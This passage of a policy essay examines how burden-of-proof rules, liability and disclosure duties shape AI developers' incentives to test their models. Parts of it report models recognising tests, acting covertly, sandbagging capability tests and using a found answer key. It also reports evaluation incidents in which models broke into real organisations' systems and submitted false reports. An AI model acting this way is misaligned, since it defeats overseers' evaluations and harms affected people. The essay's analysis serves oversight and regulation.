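An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), put the best rate at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The method also determines how large a trial should be. A drug that 100,000 people will take needs a larger trial than one for 10,000, because a mistake would affect more people. By the same reasoning, an AI model for the general public should get more thorough testing than one for a few hundred vetted professionals.

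These estimates support varying the threshold with the stakes, but the numbers do not apply to AI. A dying patient who tries a risky drug bears most of the risk and can refuse it, while the people who would catch an engineered virus never agreed to the risk. Statisticians can also design a trial so that an ineffective drug passes only 2.5% of the time. AI testers cannot do the same because they have no large collection of models known to be dangerous on which to try out an evaluation. The imaginary test above passes 20% of dangerous models, eight times the usual rate for ineffective drugs, and real evaluations could be better or worse.

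Drug regulators have been slow to adopt this approach. The FDA issued guidance in January 2026 on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first method in the guidance still calibrates a trial to a fixed rate of false approvals, according to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

Montazerhodjat and Lo also run the calculation backwards, from the error rate that regulators accept to how harmful each kind of error would have to be to justify it. They conclude that current standards put more weight on keeping out ineffective drugs than on letting in effective ones. This method partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. A regulator that declines to estimate the harms still has to choose a default rule. If it allows the release of models that it thinks have a 2% chance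 of being dangerous, it is treating the release of a dangerous model as at most 49 times as bad as holding back a safe one, and others can dispute that ratio once the regulator states it.

### Testing, approving and withdrawing

A regulator can ask for more tests before deciding whether to approve a product, and it may be able to withdraw the product later. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2021) model learning both before and after release. A planner is initially unsure whether a product is good for society and updates its estimate as evidence arrives. Before release, each experiment costs money. After release, the planner learns from ordinary use at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

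The best policy has separate thresholds for abandoning, releasing and withdrawing the product. For example, the planner might abandon testing if its confidence that the product is good falls below 50%, release the product at 95%, and withdraw it if confidence then drops below 80%. The percentages are invented, but their order follows from the model. Release requires the most confidence because the planner can still learn more without exposing the public. Withdrawal is final and ends the learning, so the planner should keep a released product available despite some unfavorable evidence. In this example, a planner with 70% confidence in an untested product should run an experiment, a result that neither a simple duty to prove safety nor a simple duty to prove danger would produce.

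Without regulation or liability, a company in this model would release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Liability corrects this well if the company collects the whole benefit of a good product. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes the company run too few experiments and withdraw too early. Henry and colleagues conclude that in this case a regulator should shield the company from lawsuits and set lenient standards for approval and withdrawal. They see this approach in how governments handled Covid vaccines. Regulators came under pressure to approve the vaccines quickly, and several governments promised companies legal protection.

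On this reasoning, an AI model that helps researchers all over the world find medicines should get easier approval and face less liability than one whose developer captures most of its value. But this reasoning depends on the assumptions that withdrawing a product removes it from use and that everyone can see the test results. Nobody can recall published weights, and AI developers can keep many of their results private. A regulator should therefore require more confidence before release when it can learn or undo less afterward.

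Even when withdrawal is possible, it can be expensive. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities, such as company mergers, whose effects become clear only after they begin and which are costly to reverse. In some of these cases, the regulator does better by promising not to reopen its decision. Businesses that build on an AI model would welcome such a promise, but a regulator could hardly keep it for a model that changes every few months.

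### What AI tests can prove

In the worked example, everyone knew how often the test catches a dangerous model, but nobody knows this for real evaluations. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviors. It also warns that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources.

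How much a test result should count depends heavily on how hard the testers tried. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks that did not concern hacking, they allowed each attempt 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as usual and let the models submit answers repeatedly. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual token budgets. The cybersecurity results, which came from earlier tests with similarly large budgets, also improved with more tokens. In one of those tests, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, a model could spend up to 100 million tokens.

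Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can become weaker over time. If it once caught 80% of dangerous models and now catches 40%, a clean result that used to satisfy a 1% threshold no longer does.

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores over a range of budgets. That would help a regulator match the test to the threat, since a small budget shows what a lone criminal could do and a large one what a government could. A legal trigger based on a test score should also specify the test's budget and tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a test setup unless it says how the testers brought the ability out.

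More effort does not help if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show how this can invalidate a convincing calculation in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They imagine a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code once in use. If a misaligned assistant did this at random in 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests. A clean record would therefore reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

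But a misaligned assistant that can always recognize a test will pass all 1,000. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a misaligned assistant has this ability. If the chance of misalignment was 50% before testing, a clean record lowers it to about 9%, and a million more tests of the same kind would not lower it further. If it was 2%, a clean record lowers it to about 0.2%. Tests can therefore support a release if there are other good reasons to trust the model, but they are not enough on their own.

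There is evidence that models recognize tests. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of this in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of the ordinary conversations they examined. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), which reports these figures, cautions that recognizing a test is not the same as behaving differently in it. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research comes closer to showing an effect on behavior. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, the model acted covertly more often.

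In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests and passes because the legal limit is 10%. If being tested reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the model should have failed.

A model may also hide what it can do. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that better prompts did not reliably expose such underperformance. Extra training did, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so testers could wrongly accuse those models.

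A bad result usually deserves more weight than a good one. A model that breaks into a secure computer during a test has shown that it can do so, while a model that fails may have lacked time, tools or a reason to try. But a bad result can still be misleading. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it, so its score overstated its research skills. Benchmarks also often overstate how useful a model is in practice. A developer should be able to rebut a bad result with evidence of this kind, much as an employer can explain a suspicious pattern. It should also have to show how hard the testers tried before it can rely on a clean result.

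Even a good clean result may no longer be enough after the model changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues limit their proposed audits to the version of the model that the auditors tested. Suppose a model with a clean result has a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, and an update has a 1% chance of making a safe model dangerous. After the update, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1.4%. The developer would need a new clean result under a 1% threshold but not under a 5% threshold. Requiring full retesting after every minor correction would be wasteful, so a regulator would have to specify which changes require it, such as further training or access to new tools.

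### Who is asking, and for how long

The same evidence can justify one request but not another, because D depends on what the other side would have to do. A month's delay hurts a developer much more than handing over test results, and a permanent ban hurts more than a delay.

| Request | Evidence needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An injured person asks a court for the developer's records | A plausible claim | Law under the EU's Product Liability Directive, once a country has implemented it |
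| Someone at risk asks for test results before any injury | A plausible case that the model endangers them | Proposal |
| A regulator orders a temporary hold | Reasonable grounds to suspect danger | Proposal |
| A regulator orders a lasting ban | More than for a hold, after the developer has had a chance to answer | Proposal |
| A US court orders a temporary halt (preliminary injunction) | The probable outcome of the case, weighed against the harm to each side | Established law |
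| A US court orders a lasting halt (permanent injunction) | Irreparable injury that money cannot remedy, a favorable balance of hardships, and no harm to the public interest | Established law, once the plaintiff has proved its claim |

A low threshold for disclosure makes sense because unnecessary disclosure costs little. Suppose it would cost a company €20,000 to assemble its records, and without them a sound claim worth €480,000 would fail. The formula puts the threshold at 20 / (20 + 480), or 4%. If claimants had to show that they were more likely than not to succeed before seeing the records, they would often lose because the evidence they needed was in those records. The threshold should be higher if disclosure is dangerous, for example because the records describe how to make a virus, unless a court or regulator can examine them in confidence.

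Suppose a model will be useful for three years and each month is worth the same. The loss from a one-month hold is then a thirty-sixth of D. If testers can establish within that month whether the model is dangerous, and the two mistakes are equally harmful, the hold is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 37, or 2.7%. A lasting ban would require a chance above 50%.

Delay may cost a developer more than this, because a frontier model is worth most before competitors catch up. If one month's delay cost a quarter of D, the threshold for the hold would rise to 20%. If the testers would learn nothing during the month, the hold would only postpone the same decision.

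A regulator could also keep renewing short holds until they amounted to a ban. To prevent this, a law could require new evidence for each extension and let a court review it. Conner suggests temporary restrictions with court review, which would provide part of this protection. No court reviewed the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

Courts already distinguish between temporary and lasting orders. Kaplow notes that judges deciding a preliminary injunction normally consider both the likely outcome and how much a mistake would harm each side, much as in the formula. The nonprofits suing five AI companies want a lasting order, so showing that their claim might succeed will not be enough.

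For a lasting ban by a regulator, the formula can give a threshold far below 50%, which seems to conflict with the ordinary standard of proof. The benzene case suggests a way to combine them. The agency had to show that a risk more likely than not existed, but the risk itself could be small. A legislature could similarly let a regulator ban a model if it is more likely than not that the chance of serious danger exceeds 5%.

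The flagged model in the worked example has a 25% chance of being dangerous, so it would qualify for a ban if the regulator could defend the figures behind that estimate. But if the developer showed that the test wrongly flags a third of safe models instead of 5%, the chance of danger would fall to just under 5%, and the regulator would lose.

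## Whether burden rules lead developers to test more or less

A threshold for shifting the burden of proof is useful only if someone has run a test. The developer usually decides whether to test, and it knows that an alarming result could delay its release or help someone sue it. Burden rules therefore also affect how much evidence gets produced.

### When it pays to look

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to find out how dangerous their activities are. It does under strict liability, because a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will buy a test whenever the test prevents more harm than it costs, which is also what the public would want.

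Under negligence law, a developer's incentive to test depends on how courts treat ignorance. A company that never looked for a risk has a good excuse if the court judges its precautions by what it knew at the time, but not if the court treats the failure to look as careless in itself. Companies may even investigate too much. Kaplow and Shavell argued that a company pays no damages once it takes the care the law requires, so it can gain more than society does from learning exactly how much care that is.

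The result for strict liability may change when companies can buy insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, find that a company may then prefer not to learn about its risk, even if learning is free. A company that hasn't looked can buy insurance at the average price, while one that learns it is dangerous has to pay more. A company that dislikes uncertainty may prefer the certain average price to knowing which precautions to take. Compulsory insurance for AI developers could therefore discourage testing, unless insurers tested the systems themselves, as Trout and colleagues propose.

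### When disclosure is compulsory

A law that makes companies publish whatever they find can leave the public with less information. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show this with a model in which each company can pay to learn how much harm its product does. If disclosure is voluntary, a company announces good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Buyers distrust a company that says nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding something or never tested. Compulsory disclosure makes testing less attractive in two ways. It stops companies from hiding bad news, and it helps companies that never tested, because buyers no longer suspect them of hiding anything.

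Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The company earns 12 if buyers know it is safe, 2 if they know it is risky, and 6 if they know it is untested. It earns 5 if buyers can't tell whether the company didn't test or is hiding a bad result. When disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests earns 7 on average, which is 1 more than it would earn without testing. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests earns 8.5 on average, which is 3.5 more than it would earn without testing. A test that costs 2 is therefore worth buying only if the company can hide a bad result.

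Compulsory disclosure may still be better overall than voluntary disclosure, because buyers learn the bad news as well as the good, but Polinsky and Shavell prove only that either rule can be better. Either can also be better under negligence law, because companies in the model take the required care and never pay damages. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference. Buyers expect full compensation for any harm, so they have no reason to care about the risk, and the company includes the expected compensation in its price.

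These results rest on several assumptions:

- The harm falls on buyers, who cannot reduce it by being careful.
- A company cannot prove to buyers that it has not tested.
- The government can at least sometimes find out what a company knows.
- Nobody regulates the testing itself.

The last assumption matters most for policy. If the government could perfectly control how much companies test, compulsory disclosure would not discourage testing.

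The model does not fit AI very well. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never have bought the AI system that helped the attacker, and no developer could compensate the victims of an epidemic. Customers may also care little about a danger to strangers, so a developer with a bad result probably has more to fear from regulators and courts than from lost sales. But developers still have a reason not to test whenever a bad result would hurt them much more than not knowing would.

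### Leaks and recalls

In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee studies harm that nobody can discover until some early customers have suffered it. If the seller is strictly liable for this harm but pays only ordinary compensation, it may secretly test too much, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. It may also test too little, for fear that a whistleblower will leak a bad result. Lee finds that punitive damages tailored to the circumstances could solve both problems, and that immunity for unknowable harm would be simpler. Immunity would be risky for AI, because the parties would often disagree about whether a harm was unknowable or the developer had not looked hard enough.

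Liability can also discourage research after a product goes on sale. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck launched in 1999. Early studies suggested a risk to the heart, but Merck didn't withdraw the drug until a new study supported the finding in September 2004. Thousands of lawsuits followed. Lawsuits over Baycol, a Bayer drug that was also recalled, rose from none to almost 15,000 within a year.

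A recall prevents future harm, but it also alerts past customers that they may have a claim. The manufacturer may therefore leave a dangerous product on sale and avoid research that could force it to decide whether to recall the product. Ben-Shahar suggests changing the rules of evidence to limit liability after a recall. An AI developer considering withdrawing a model faces the same problem if the model has already harmed people who do not know the cause.

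### What a developer would choose

Suppose a test costs a developer $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a danger. Fixing the danger would delay the release and cost $50 million. The developer would not release the model without the fix, because its own test records would then prove the victims' case. Testing therefore costs an average of $6 million, with $1 million for the test and $5 million for the 10% chance of a delay.

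If the developer doesn't test and the model is dangerous, the model does $200 million of harm. The average harm from not testing is $20 million, so society would want the test. But the developer pays only when victims win. If victims can prove their case 10% of the time, the developer pays an average of $2 million for not testing, so it doesn't test.

Suppose the court presumes that an untested model was defective and caused the harm. If this raises the victims' chance of winning to 80%, not testing costs the developer $16 million, so it tests. At a 30% chance, not testing would cost the same as testing, because 30% of $20 million is $6 million.

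The presumption works less well if any test is enough to avoid it. Suppose a weak test costs $100,000 and finds only one danger in ten. Occasional delays raise its average cost to $600,000, and $18 million of expected harm remains. If victims then have only a 10% chance of winning, the developer can expect to pay $1.8 million in damages, which brings its total cost to $2.4 million.

| Rule | No test | Weak test | Good test | Developer's cheapest choice |
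|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove their case | $2 million | $2.4 million | $6 million | No test |
| Presumption if there was no test | $16 million | $2.4 million | $6 million | Weak test |
| Presumption unless there was a good test | $16 million | $15 million | $6 million | Good test |
| Ban on release without any test | Not allowed | $2.4 million | $6 million | Weak test |
| Ban on release without a good test | Not allowed | Not allowed | $6 million | Good test |
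| Strict liability, with every victim paid | $20 million | $18.6 million | $6 million | Good test |

Unlike the presumption, a ban on untested release works even if victims could never prove anything. But unless the law sets a minimum standard for the test, the developer will choose the weak test, and expected harm will fall only from $20 million to $18 million.

Strict liability leads a developer to run a good test here only if the developer can pay the damages. A company with $50 million in assets would lose at most $5 million on average by not testing, so it would rather take the risk.

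Most of the cost of testing comes from the delay after a bad result. If the developer could instead release the model with safeguards that cost $10 million, testing would cost $2 million on average, the same as not testing under the ordinary burden of proof. Regulators can therefore encourage testing by reducing the cost of a bad result, as well as by making it more expensive not to test.

Rules that shift the burden only after an alarming test result also have this problem, because a developer can avoid the trigger by not running the test. Careful wording can prevent this. For example, under a "cannot rule out" rule like Anthropic's in 2025, an untested model is still subject to the stricter safeguards.

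### Designing a test to persuade

Even a developer that reports every result honestly can gain from choosing the test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows why with an example in which 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it incriminates. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and interprets the results correctly.

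A developer could do the same with a regulator that allows release when the chance of danger is at most 5%. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A perfect test would pass only the 900 safe ones. A test that passes all the safe models and 47 of the dangerous ones would pass 947. Slightly less than 5% of those would be dangerous, so the regulator would approve them all. A test that caught more of the dangerous models would only reduce the number that developers could release.

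If the regulator accepted only a 1% chance of danger, the test would have to catch 91 of the 100 dangerous models. If it accepted a 10% chance, the developer would not need a test. A stricter standard of proof therefore leads to better tests, at least when the regulator understands them. A real regulator would know much less than the judge in the example, and a developer might persuade it with an even weaker test.

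### Chemical makers and their studies

The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that chemical makers have strong reasons not to study the harm their products do. Research is expensive, and a worrying result can lead to regulation and lawsuits. Victims usually need research to prove that a chemical caused their illness, so a company that does none is harder to sue. In 1997, Wagner had proposed that manufacturers that had not done basic safety tests should have to prove their product did not cause the harm, much like the presumption in the payoff example.

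Most notices to the EPA under the 1976 chemicals law lacked test data, which is consistent with Wagner's argument. But this is weak evidence that companies deliberately stayed ignorant, because the law did not require the tests and companies may have skipped them just to save money.

Companies also withheld studies they already had. The 1976 law required them to tell the EPA promptly about evidence of a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered limited fines, capped at $1 million per company, to those that searched their files and handed over studies they should have submitted earlier. It received more than 10,000 studies.

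Chemical makers had clearly done more research than the public record suggested. Some had been unsure which studies they had to report, so not every late study had been deliberately concealed. But a limited amnesty brought out thousands of studies that companies had failed to report under a duty in force for more than a decade, though it could only reveal research that had already been done.

In the 1990s many American states passed laws to encourage companies to look for their own environmental violations. Some laws kept internal audits out of court (a privilege), and others reduced penalties for violations that companies reported themselves (an immunity). A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that these laws led more plants to carry out audits.

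Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found more encouraging results in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), a study of an EPA program that reduces penalties for self-reported violations. Facilities were more likely to report if they had immunity from prosecution, and if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement. Leniency seems to work better when a company thinks the regulator may find the problem anyway. However, the study measured reporting, so it is weaker evidence of whether companies searched harder for problems.

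### What AI developers publish

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that only three of seven leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Much like the buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model, outsiders could not tell whether the other four had done little testing or had withheld the results.

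Companies also became less open about more ordinary matters. Academic researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on whether they disclose things like their training data and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. This should make silence about those risks less common. But the duty covers the assessments a developer makes under its own safety framework, so a developer with a narrow framework has less to report.

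Some developers test and publish more than the law requires. The three companies in the 2025 index had little legal reason to report their results. They may have wanted to build trust, and they needed the tests to decide which safeguards to use. The theory explains why developers may test too little, but they have motives besides avoiding lawsuits.

### Incidents in old logs

A developer can also be unaware of what its own records contain. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations.

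The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, they did. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the attack.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an outside reviewer of the incidents. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other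 developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find the January incident.

That fall, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases. Models had exploited a basic software flaw, gotten around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. One model had sent the State Department 20 visa applications, one in May and the rest in August.

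Philadelphia officials criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report a false murder tip that one of its models had submitted in July (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). But Anthropic did not discover the tip until late September, and it told the police in early October (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). A stricter deadline for reporting known incidents would therefore have shortened the delay by a week or two at most.

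The White House issued its disclosure order on October 9. Its task force on advanced AI said that compliance was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delayed notification, but specified no penalties (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

A developer can disclose only the incidents it finds, so one that searches its logs thoroughly will have more to report and more damage to repair. The order could therefore discourage the kind of search that Anthropic carried out. Anthropic searched before the order existed, and probably expected an incident to look worse if somebody else found it first. A smaller developer that attracts less attention might decide not to search.

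OpenAI has asked Congress to make developers give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web. Such a duty, like the White House order, depends on how well the developer monitors its models.

About a week after the order, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that deals more directly with ignorance. The agencies recommend that developers keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what their agents did, and investigate the causes of incidents. The guidance also covers near misses, which could have become incidents. Hoefer warns that the resulting reports could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when, so companies may hesitate to write them candidly.

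### Curing ignorance and curing silence

Some remedies make developers learn more about their models, while others only make them share what they already know.

| Remedy | Does it reduce ignorance? | Does it reduce silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests | Yes, for the dangers the tests cover | Only if developers must hand over the results |
| Adverse inference from missing tests | Yes, if a lawsuit is likely and poor tests count as missing | Yes, if withheld results count as missing |
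| Protected reporting | Only a little | Yes |
| Outside testers | Yes, if they have enough access | Yes, if they can publish |
| Documentation duties | Partly | Yes |

Requiring tests is the most direct way to learn about a product's risks, but companies may test only what the law specifies. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to check whether the smoke was poisonous. AI abilities change much faster than bicycles, so a regulator would need the power to update the tests without waiting for a new law. It would also have to check the quality of the tests, since companies have filed deficient data under REACH.

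An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have produced it. Courts usually draw one when a party has hidden or destroyed evidence. The EU's Product Liability Directive works in a similar way when a defendant fails to disclose evidence it has. To apply to a developer that never tested, the inference would have to cover tests the developer should have run. That would be fair only if developers knew in advance which tests they were expected to run.

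An adverse inference of this kind could work well for common injuries that lead to lawsuits. It would help less with a cyberattack whose victim never learns that AI was involved, or a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. For those risks, a regulator could apply the same idea before release by assuming the model has any capability the developer has not tested for.

Protected reporting mainly encourages people to disclose known problems. Trout and colleagues want a voluntary, anonymized database of AI incidents, modeled on NASA's for aviation. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. They already know about their mistakes, so the program does not have to persuade them to look. Protection could encourage AI developers to search a little more for problems by making a bad discovery less damaging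 to them, but the state audit laws suggest that the effect may be small.

Too much protection would also harm victims. In the Workday case, legal privilege already keeps the company's bias tests from people who need them to prove discrimination. A safe harbor could protect the report a developer writes for the regulator but leave the logs and test results available to a court. Trout and colleagues would combine voluntary reporting with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, so that a developer couldn't use anonymity to hide the worst ones.

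Outside testers can find things that a developer would rather not look for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access but has since stopped doing so. Like the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the institute's tests created some of the danger they were meant to measure, so a law that requires more tests should also require safe places to run them.

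METR's review helped indirectly, because Anthropic found the January incident while preparing the records METR needed. But a developer can still limit what outsiders see. Casper and colleagues would require an independent risk assessment that describes the testers' access and methods as well as their findings. They would also make developers state whether they offer outside researchers a safe harbor, typically a promise not to sue them or close their accounts for testing a model in good faith.

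One argument for compulsory documentation starts from the familiar legal advice to avoid writing about dangers. A guide for companies on the legal website FindLaw warns that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design problem, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about a fire in a Pinto car, Ford's internal documents helped the plaintiffs. A company that follows the advice may leave both the public and its own managers less informed.

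Casper and colleagues argue that if every developer must document its risks and precautions, none can gain an advantage by keeping quiet about them. They propose giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version. Courts could then compare a defendant's documentation with that of its competitors. None of the seven governments they surveyed had such a rule in February 2025.

Comparing each developer's testing with that of other developers would push them to run tests as well as to disclose the results. If four developers had run trials to see whether their models helped novices make a virus, a fifth would have to explain why it had not. But the comparison would miss a danger that no developer had tested for, and it could encourage all of them to settle on the same weak test.

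Critics object that these documents could lead to more lawsuits and stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people it was necessary. This is a good reply to the claim that documentation rules automatically lead to heavier regulation, but a developer that expects its documents to persuade people will still be tempted to learn less. Their proposal to protect and reward whistleblowers has the same problem. In Lee's model, fear of a leak is itself a reason not to test, so these protections would work better alongside a duty to run the tests.
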